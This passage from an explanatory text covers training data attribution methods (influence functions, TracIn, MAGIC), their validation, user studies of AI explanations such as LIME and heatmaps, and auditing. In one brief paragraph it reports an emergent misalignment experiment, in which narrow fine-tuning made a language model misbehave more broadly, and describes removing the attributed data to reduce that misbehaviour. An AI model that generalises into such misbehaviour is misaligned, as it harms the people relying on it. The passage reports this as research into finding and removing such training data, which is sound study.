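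Let L(z, θ) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits example z. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss. Giving one example z a little extra weight ε changes the goal to

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At θ̂ the average loss is flat, so its gradient is zero. The extra term adds a gradient of ε∇L(z, θ̂), and the parameters move until the gradient of the average loss cancels it. The distance depends on how sharply the average loss curves, which the Hessian H (the matrix of its second derivatives) describes. The parameters therefore change at the rate

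dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting parameter change by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the influence estimate:

change in test loss from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the result is positive, the example helped the model with this input.

Suppose a model predicts a beer's rating as θ times the number of words of praise in the review, and its loss is half the squared error. It trains on three reviews. A has one word of praise and a rating of 1, B has two words and a rating of 2, and C has one word and a rating of 4, a typing error for 1. The best fit is θ = 1.5. The prediction for C is 2.5 too low, so the gradient of its loss is −2.5. H is the average of the squared word counts, (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The estimated change in θ from removing C is (1/3) × (1/2) × (−2.5) = −0.42.

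| Review removed | Estimated change in θ | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| B | +0.33 | +1.00 |
| C | −0.42 | −0.50 |

The estimates for A and C are close, but the one for B is much too small, so B ranks behind C even though it matters most. The error arises because the formula treats the curvature as fixed, although B accounts for two thirds of it. With 1,000 copies of each review, removing a single copy would hardly affect the curvature, so the estimates would be accurate to within 0.1% and C would correctly rank first.

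A neural network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang compute only its product with a vector. The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. This is often untrue of neural networks, so researchers usually apply damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

### Similarity search and training traces

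A simpler way to explain a prediction is to show the training examples most similar to the input. For a new review with one word of praise, this method would rank A and C equally, although removing C changes θ five times as much. Similarity also doesn't show whether a training example helped or harmed the prediction. Koh and Liang show a training image of a handwritten 7 that made their model less confident that another 7 was a 7.

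TracIn, one of the methods that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review in *dattri-LLM*, follows the training process through saved copies of the network, called checkpoints. A training step on example z moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss. If the test input's loss has a similar gradient, the same step lowers that loss too. TracIn adds up these effects:

score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ × ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(test, θₜ)

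where θₜ are the parameters at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the size of the training steps. This needs no Hessian, but it leaves out how a step on one example changes the steps that follow. SOURCE approximates those later effects by dividing training into a few segments. MAGIC, introduced by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) in *MAGIC*, computes them by differentiating through every training step.

### Removing one example

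Koh and Liang first tested their estimates on a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential examples, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. On a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. In that test they continued training from the finished network instead of starting again from random parameters.

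Later tests on larger networks were less favorable. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) measured rank correlations between estimated and actual effects for the 40 training images with the highest estimates. For the digit image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 on the small network and 0.22 on the much deeper ResNet-50. On a single small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test input, so a good result for one prediction did not guarantee a good result for another.

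Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also had a strong effect, but its direction varied. For a tiny network that classified flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. For ResNet-18 on color photographs, the correlation for the image with the highest loss was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

The test itself may cause some of the poor scores. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15. Training the network for longer on all the data lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

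#### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions mostly give accurate answers to a question other than the one people have in mind. They traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources and found that three dominate:

- Retraining from random parameters can lead to a different solution, while an influence function describes changes near the existing one.
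- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones.
- Most networks stop training early, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

The other two are the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate handling of the Hessian, which contributed much less.

They then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained network and adjusts the parameters to fit a single example less well, while keeping the parameters and the network's other predictions close to their original values. The table gives rank correlations between influence estimates and three kinds of measured change for networks that classify digits.

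| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished network | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Each experiment removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so a correlation of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The first column therefore shows no detectable relation to full retraining, while the last column shows a strong relation for most networks. Basu and colleagues had found that the two kinds of retraining gave similar results, so how much they differ probably depends on the network and how long it trains.

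Bae and colleagues point out that the proximal response is good enough for finding mislabeled examples. It is not enough to show that a loan applicant would have been accepted if a certain record had never been in the training data, because that is a claim about full retraining.

### Removing many examples at once

Most recent tests remove a random subset of the training data, because that has a larger effect than removing one example. For each of several hundred subsets, researchers train a new network without that subset and record its loss on the test input. They predict each result by adding up the explainer's scores for the examples in the subset. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual results is called the linear datamodeling score, or LDS.

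Chance still affects these results, because two training runs on the same data give different networks. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much this lowers an ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of data. For an image network trained on random halves of its data, λ was 3.43, so a perfect explainer would score 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For a fine-tuned GPT-2, λ was 0.39, so a perfect explainer would score 0.85 with one run. Vary and colleagues estimate the chance variance from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it.

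Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the removed examples can change the result. This is also more useful to an auditor, who usually wants to know about one particular network rather than the average network the same data would produce. With 1% of the training data removed, their method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 on an image network, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

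Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, repeated the test on a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 400 retrained models and 50 test texts.

| Method | Approach | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

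The corresponding Pearson correlations imply that MAGIC accounted for about 96% of the variation in loss between the retrained models and EK-FAC for about 9%. EK-FAC can do better under other conditions. Vary and colleagues report 0.464 on GPT-2 after averaging its scores over ten models and comparing them with the average of five training runs per subset. Because the methods' results differ this much, a developer could try several and report whichever supports a desired claim about the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) acknowledges this risk.

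#### Limits of MAGIC

Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. That is reasonable for one disputed decision but not for thousands. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes handling many predictions together to reduce the computation.

The method also needs the original training run, which outsiders rarely have. Quirke and colleagues note that when a developer has published only a model's final parameters, MAGIC and SOURCE can explain only the user's own fine-tuning. The training procedure must be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights given to training examples have steady, predictable effects. Many standard procedures are not smooth, so a developer may have to change the procedure before training.

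Long training runs may be a further obstacle. In the full-run experiments of *MathaMAGICal* (2026), the gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, a rate that would make it roughly 50 to 150 times larger over 1,000 steps. The high scores for language models come from fine-tuning and may not hold for a model's entire training.

Even MAGIC becomes less accurate when more of the data is removed, such as 20%, because it extrapolates in a straight line. Duplicates make this worse. Suppose the beer model's training data contained A, B and ten copies of the faulty review C. The best fit would be θ = 3, and the estimated effect of removing any one copy would be only −0.07. The ten estimates add up to −0.67, but removing all ten copies changes θ by −2. Someone who checked the copies one by one would conclude that none mattered much. *GRASP* (2026) criticizes added-up scores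 for this reason and includes terms for interactions between examples.

An auditor who already suspects a particular batch of records can test its effect on the model directly by retraining without it, preferably several times. This is also the only reliable way to check an explainer's claim about that batch. Liu and colleagues have run several of the less computationally demanding methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but repeated retraining at that size would be far too expensive for most auditors.

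### Finding the text behind a language model's answer

A high LDS shows that an explainer predicts the effects of removing random data, but the few examples at the top of its list may not be the ones a person is looking for. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) treats predicting these effects and finding those examples as separate tests.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used small language models to test the training sentences that an influence function ranks highest. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences must have been responsible. They then counted how many of the influence function's top ten sentences were among those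 removed.

In the largest model, the best method reached 86% for phrases such as "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". A keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time. For facts, such as the capital of Poland, the best results were 35% on a general collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

The results for facts may look worse than they are. A sentence counted as correct only if it named both the city and the country. For less common names, however, Sindlinger and colleagues had also removed sentences that mentioned just one of the two, so some sentences counted as wrong may have helped the model learn the fact. Other answers were probably real errors, such as the fragments (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23.") that made up 22% of the top sentences on Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to a scaling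 step that favors very short texts.

### Mislabeled and contaminated data

Example-based explainers can reveal faults that word scores cannot. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the others, which left three returns among four children, and the model then made many wrong predictions for children. LIME or SHAP could have shown that a patient's age raised the predicted chance of return. For one of these predictions, the influence function identified the four children, each of whom had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. A prediction based on four records is unlikely to hold elsewhere, even if age is a medically sensible reason for it.

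In another experiment, they reversed the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam dataset and ranked all the emails by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same email. Checking the emails in this order would have found the reversed labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. Both experiments used logistic regression, for which influence functions are accurate.

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model partly on biology texts and used MAGIC to find the words that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of words raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random words. They also describe an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more generally. Removing the training data that an explainer identified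 as responsible reduced the misbehavior at least as much as removing the data flagged by a leading classifier of harmful text. These explainers can therefore find training data that affects a large model's behavior, even though their rankings of individual examples may be unreliable.

A list of training examples does not show what the network learned from them. In Koh and Liang's comparison of dog and fish pictures, one of the most helpful images for recognizing a fish was a dog, and the ranking does not explain why. Even a reader who looks closely at the top-ranked example may see nothing wrong with it. Koh and Liang attacked 591 test images separately, and for 335 of them they reversed the network's prediction by changing a single training image so slightly that people could not see the difference.

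Some methods identify the important part of a training example. Koh and Liang's formula can be extended to measure the effect of changing one feature of an example, and for the four children it identified the feature that marked them as children. MAGIC can score individual words in the training text. Neither method shows which words of a new input the network relied on. For the beer review, an influence function might find a hundred reviews that taught the network to give high palate ratings, but it would not show whether the network had used "gorgeous" or "mouthfeel".

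## Experiments with people who read explanations

A faithful explanation does not improve decisions if its readers keep accepting the same bad predictions. To test whether explanations help, researchers compare decisions made by people who see only a model's predictions with decisions made by people who also see explanations. Explanations can lead people to accept predictions more often, make more correct decisions, or better judge which predictions to reject. Many studies measure only one of these outcomes.

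Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and 80 of them are right. A reader who rejects a prediction gives the opposite answer. The table shows three invented groups of readers.

| What the group sees | Predictions accepted | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 70 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 94 | 76 | 2 | 78 |
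| Informative explanation | 70 | 66 | 16 | 82 |

The persuasive explanation raises readers' accuracy by 8 points, although they catch only 2 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. They do better only because the model is usually right. If it were right half the time and readers behaved the same way, they would make about 53 correct decisions, compared with 63 for the group that saw no explanation. The informative explanation does not change how often people accept predictions, so a study that measured only acceptance would not detect its benefit.

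Over-reliance is accepting wrong predictions, and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. To measure both, a study needs correct and wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow the advice counted as an improvement. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired participants' performance.

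### The average effect

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people who were given an AI system's predictions with explanations did better on average than people with no support. Most of this benefit came from the predictions, and the explanations added little. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average gain may be an overestimate. The type of explanation alone made no significant difference.

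An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons shows the same pattern. They read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the neurosurgeons worked under the three conditions in sequence.

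In another meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues used a stricter standard, comparing a person working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, report that across the 74 studies in that meta-analysis, the combination did worse on average, and explanations did not change this. People who fall short of this standard may still do better with the AI than without it.

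### Following the AI when it is wrong

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made 6,400 decisions about census or student records with the help of AI predictions. Those who also read a neutral explanation from a language model followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. The rate of following the AI did not keep rising as the wording became more persuasive, and it tapered off for the most extreme explanations. Because this rate includes both correct and incorrect predictions, it doesn't show whether people were right to rely on the AI more.

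In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers judged tutoring situations. On questions the AI got wrong, tutors who saw only its answer were wrong 66% of the time, and crowd workers 76%. People who saw no AI answer made significantly fewer errors on these questions. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. Tutors resisted wrong answers better than crowd workers in most conditions, but the difference was not significant when the explanation was only written reasoning.

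The overview *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that contrastive explanations, which give reasons for and against an answer, reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. It also concludes that feature-based explanations, the type that LIME and SHAP produce, do not reliably help people match their trust to the AI's ability and can increase over-reliance.

### Fraud analysts using LIME and SHAP

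Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter on professionals doing their usual work. TreeInterpreter works only on models built from decision trees. Three analysts decided whether to approve payments to an online retailer. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with a model's fraud score, and finally both of these with an explanation listing six features. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would have been 50% accurate.

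| Information shown | Transactions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

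With explanations, the analysts were 5.5 to 8.7 points more accurate than with the model's score alone. They were less accurate than with only the data and no model, but they worked faster.

Apart from the time savings, most of these differences could be due to chance. None of the gains in accuracy over the score alone was statistically significant. The drop in accuracy when the analysts first saw the score had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because Jesus and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. They chose the number of transactions for the last stage to detect differences of 15 points. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

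The analysts saw only transactions the model was uncertain about, since the company's system decides the clear cases automatically. This may be why the score did not help them. It also limits what an explanation could add, because a faithful explanation of an uncertain score cannot supply evidence the model lacks.

After each explained transaction, the analysts rated the explanation. They rated TreeInterpreter most favorably, although they were least accurate with it. The differences in accuracy were too small to rank the explainers, but the ratings cannot replace a measurement of accuracy. The study does not report how often analysts rejected the model's wrong scores, so it provides no direct evidence about whether they relied on the model too much.

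### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help people reject bad predictions. They showed 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. After two cases without AI, each clinician saw three predictions from a standard model and three from a biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-rays as explanations.

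The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

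| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight increase in harm to undoing more than half of it, so the study doesn't prove that the heatmaps were useless. But they did not come close to restoring the clinicians' original accuracy.

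This is strong evidence that showing people a model's bad reason may not be enough, because the heatmaps did highlight irrelevant parts of the X-ray. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the image affected the prediction. The clinicians had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was responding to age, and then discount its prediction. A list of features that named age might have worked better, but this experiment did not test one.

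### Finding a fault with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people. In the first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers with the cleaned version that did better on web pages. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with up to six words for each of six documents, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

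The researchers compared LIME with the greedy method from their simulations, and compared randomly chosen documents with documents chosen to cover many important words. Each of the four combinations had 100 participants. In every condition, most participants chose the better of two classifiers, and they did best with LIME and the selected documents. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment does not measure how much explanations help compared with having none. Choosing between two classifiers is also easier than judging one on its own, because participants only had to decide which list of words looked more sensible.

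In the second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words to remove before retraining. Ten people each produced a new version. Five more people then edited each of those, and five more edited each of the results, producing 250 classifiers in the last round. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had no training in machine learning and each round took only 3.6 minutes on average. Workers who saw selected documents removed an average of 200 words, and 174 of these were each chosen by at least half of the workers.

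Many errors in an explanation matter little in this task. If an explanation lists a meaningless word that the classifier never used, removing the word does little harm, but the same error could lead someone to reject a sound prediction. Nobody tested whether people would have done as well with a plain list of common words from the training data.

#### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the third and best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

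"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment with a classifier that labels photos as wolves or huskies. 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the other two mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing explanations of the same predictions.

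| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow mentioned it after seeing the explanations. LIME can make an obvious fault easier for people with this training to notice.

The experiment does not show how well LIME would reveal less obvious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues chose a fault that anyone can recognize in a highlighted photograph, and the two mistakes were already strong clues. No group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may have come from further thought or from the hint that something was wrong. The students' loss of trust was justified, but they did not see a sound classifier, so we cannot tell whether they would have trusted one any more than this one.

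The clinicians had a harder task. The students answered direct questions about how the classifier worked and whether they trusted it, while the clinicians had to diagnose patients and saw biased predictions alongside standard ones. Snow is also easier than bone density to recognize as a bad reason for a prediction. An auditor examining a model for faults is more like the students, while a doctor reading one explanation during a consultation is more like the clinicians.

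### Predicting what the model will do

Some experiments test how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME and four other explainers this way with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The models classified movie reviews as favorable or unfavorable and predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

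In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They repeated the test after studying the same examples with explanations. In the other test, they saw an input and the model's prediction and had to predict the model's output for an altered version, first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal balanced the examples so that students could not succeed just by giving the correct label.

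With LIME, accuracy on the census data rose by 11.3 percentage points from an average baseline of 70.7% (confidence interval about 2 to 20 points). On movie reviews it rose by only 1.0 point from a baseline of 62.7% (interval about −9 to 11). LIME's result on the census data was the only significant one among the ten combinations of explainer and dataset. Each student served as their own comparison, so part of any improvement could come from seeing the same material twice.

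One of the reviews shows how LIME can fail to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as favorable. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant", and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction became unfavorable. LIME had listed all three original words, but their weights were each below 0.04, and the baseline was 0.91. A reader relying on those numbers would expect the prediction to stay the same.

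The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating on movie reviews, where it made almost no difference to their accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings helped the students make better predictions.

L2X's developers showed Mechanical Turk workers only the ten words that L2X had selected from a movie review and asked whether the review was favorable. The answers matched the target model's prediction for 84.4% of 500 reviews. However, the model was about 90% accurate, so anyone who can recognize a favorable review will usually agree with it. For a favorable review, ten typical words of praise would also lead workers to the right answer, even if the model had not used them. The test therefore measures whether the selected words are plausible and convey the prediction, which is possible even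 when they don't reflect how the model made it.

#### Changing how accurate the explanations are

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on whether the line had an added peak or an added valley at a certain place, but random movements created many similar ones. A heatmap showed where to look, but not which class the AI had chosen.

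The researchers shifted the heatmaps to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place, and each participant saw only one of these levels. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it, for which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Heatmap accuracy | Average correct predictions | Described the right pattern afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
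| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Unfaithful explanations clearly did harm, since almost all of the benefit was gone when the heatmaps were 70% accurate. The difference between 100% and 85% accuracy was too uncertain to interpret. Even completely accurate heatmaps helped only some people. Many participants who saw them made highly accurate predictions, but others did little better than guessing, and most could not describe the pattern afterward. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how accurately they predicted only when the heatmaps were completely accurate, so people with faulty explanations could not tell how well they had understood the AI.

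These percentages do not correspond to the error rates of LIME, SHAP and L2X on the beer reviews. Every heatmap at the 70% level was somewhat misplaced, whereas an explainer may rank the right word first in most reviews and be completely wrong in the rest. People might learn more from an explainer that is usually right, but its errors might mislead them more seriously.

### When explanations helped

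Explanations have improved decisions in some large experiments. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, randomly assigned 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with AI predictions, or with predictions and explanations. The explanations improved performance, but this could be because people followed a mostly accurate AI more often, not because they became better at rejecting its wrong predictions.

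Explanations can also help people recognize their own limits. In the experiments of *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. These explanations described the whole model, unlike those from LIME, SHAP and L2X.

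The most relevant positive result for checking predictions comes from a study of clinicians described in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. The study included both correct and incorrect recommendations, and counted a response as good if the clinician accepted a correct recommendation or rejected an incorrect one. Clinicians with explanations did better by this measure than those without. However, the review also cites this study as one of three in which over-reliance or a related bias occurred, especially when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

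People may need to learn from experience which explanations to distrust. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the 74 studies, separating those that gave participants feedback, by telling them the correct answer after each case, from those that did not. They compared how well a person did with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

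This suggests that feedback helps people use explanations, but the evidence is indirect. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Feedback could also help people use an unfaithful explanation, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation.

*Human-AI Complementarity* describes a simpler precaution, having people decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice. This can reduce over-reliance, and it does not require anyone to know the correct answer. That matters in lending, for example, because a lender who rejects an applicant usually never learns whether that person would have repaid.

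## What an audit can conclude from an explanation

Auditors mostly use explanations to draw one of three conclusions: that a prediction depended on a forbidden feature, that it did not depend on one, or that the model as a whole is sound. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence.

One pair of inputs is enough to show that a model uses a feature, if the inputs differ only in that feature and the model gives them different outputs. If the disputed prediction was made on one of those inputs, the pair also shows that the feature made a difference to that prediction. An explanation can suggest which pair to try, but an auditor has to compare the model's outputs on both inputs to establish either claim.

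No single comparison can show that a prediction did not depend on a feature. The lender's model, for example, rejects anyone who has a low income or lives in a certain district. If an applicant meets both conditions, changing either one alone does not reverse the rejection, so an auditor who changes one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Changing both together would reveal that they did, but the number of combinations doubles with every added feature. The model may also use a substitute for a feature it never receives, such as inferring an applicant's sex from occupation, and then no explanation will list sex.

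Calling a model sound is a claim about inputs that nobody has examined. Suppose an auditor reads explanations of 300 randomly chosen predictions and finds no bad reason. Even if the explainer never misses one, the auditor can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of the model's predictions rest on a bad reason. If the explainer misses a fifth of them, the limit rises to 1.2%. For a model that makes a million decisions a year, 1% is 10,000. The limit covers only bad reasons that the auditor would recognize, and only inputs like those in the sample.

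### How many flags are right

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 predictions rest on a shortcut. The explainer flags a prediction when it ranks the shortcut among the most important features. It does this for 80% of the 50 predictions (the detection rate) and for 10% of the other 950 (the false-alarm rate). It therefore raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, and misses 10 predictions that rest on the shortcut. Only 30% of its 135 flags are right, although an 80% detection rate sounds good. In general,

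share of flags that are right = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × a]

where p is the share of predictions that rest on the shortcut, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 |
| Shortcut in 1% of predictions | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 |
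| Shortcut in 20% of predictions | 240 | 160 | 67% | 40 |
| Detection rate 40% | 115 | 20 | 17% | 30 |
| Detection rate 100% | 145 | 50 | 34% | 0 |
| False-alarm rate 2% | 59 | 40 | 68% | 10 |
| False-alarm rate 30% | 325 | 40 | 12% | 10 |

Even perfect detection would raise the share of correct flags only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would raise it to 68%. A flag is also more likely to be correct if the auditor already had grounds for suspicion, because p is then higher.

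A false-alarm rate counts predictions in which the explainer flags one particular feature that the model did not use. The 2019 beer experiment instead counted reviews in which the explainer's top word was any word that the network's first stage had not passed on. LIME made this first-place error in 14.79% of the aroma reviews, but that figure can't be used as a false-alarm rate. If an auditor is checking whether a network relies on brewery names, an explainer that wrongly ranks "lacing" first makes a first-place error but raises no false alarm. If it correctly ranks another word first and puts a brewery name second, it may raise a false alarm without making a first-place error.

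An auditor can better estimate both rates by planting the suspected feature in the training data of similar networks, as in the dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend. This will probably overestimate the detection rate, because planted shortcuts are usually easier to find than natural ones.

Counting only the flags on which two explainers agree can reduce false alarms if the explainers make different mistakes. If both had the rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 32 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so 77% of the shared flags would be correct. But LIME and Kernel SHAP both work by removing words, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, requiring agreement would not remove any false flags.

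The total number of flags is also informative. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the explainer would raise about 100 flags, give or take about 10 by chance, even if no prediction rested on the shortcut. A total of 135 would therefore be strong evidence of a fault somewhere in the model, even though most of the individual flags are wrong. The auditor must know the false-alarm rate accurately, however, because at a rate of 13.5% the explainer would raise about 135 flags on a sound model too.

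### Testing a flagged feature

Since most flags in the example are wrong, an auditor should treat a flag as a reason to test the feature directly. The basic test is to change only that feature and compare the predictions before and after. The replacement should be realistic, because a gap or a nonsense word may produce an odd prediction. Making a similar change to a part of the input that should not matter also helps, because it shows how much the output moves after any edit.

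The auditor should also add the feature to inputs that lack it, because removing a shortcut may not change the prediction if other evidence in the input supports it. Adding the shortcut to an input without such evidence can reveal its influence.

These comparisons show that the model responds to the feature. They don't show whether this makes its predictions unreliable, which the auditor can test on new data where the feature no longer goes with the label. The newsgroup classifier, for example, did much worse on web pages. That drop alone does not prove that the message headers were the cause, since web pages differ from posts in many ways. But a version trained without many of the suspect features did better there, which makes the explanation much more convincing.

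Once a flag identifies a feature, auditors have no reason to test only the flagged predictions. Changing the feature in all 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 extra runs of the model, while explaining them all with LIME takes five million, at 5,000 altered copies per input. The direct test would probably also find most of the 10 predictions that the explainer missed. The explainer is therefore mainly useful for suggesting which feature to test.

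### Why a clean explanation clears nothing

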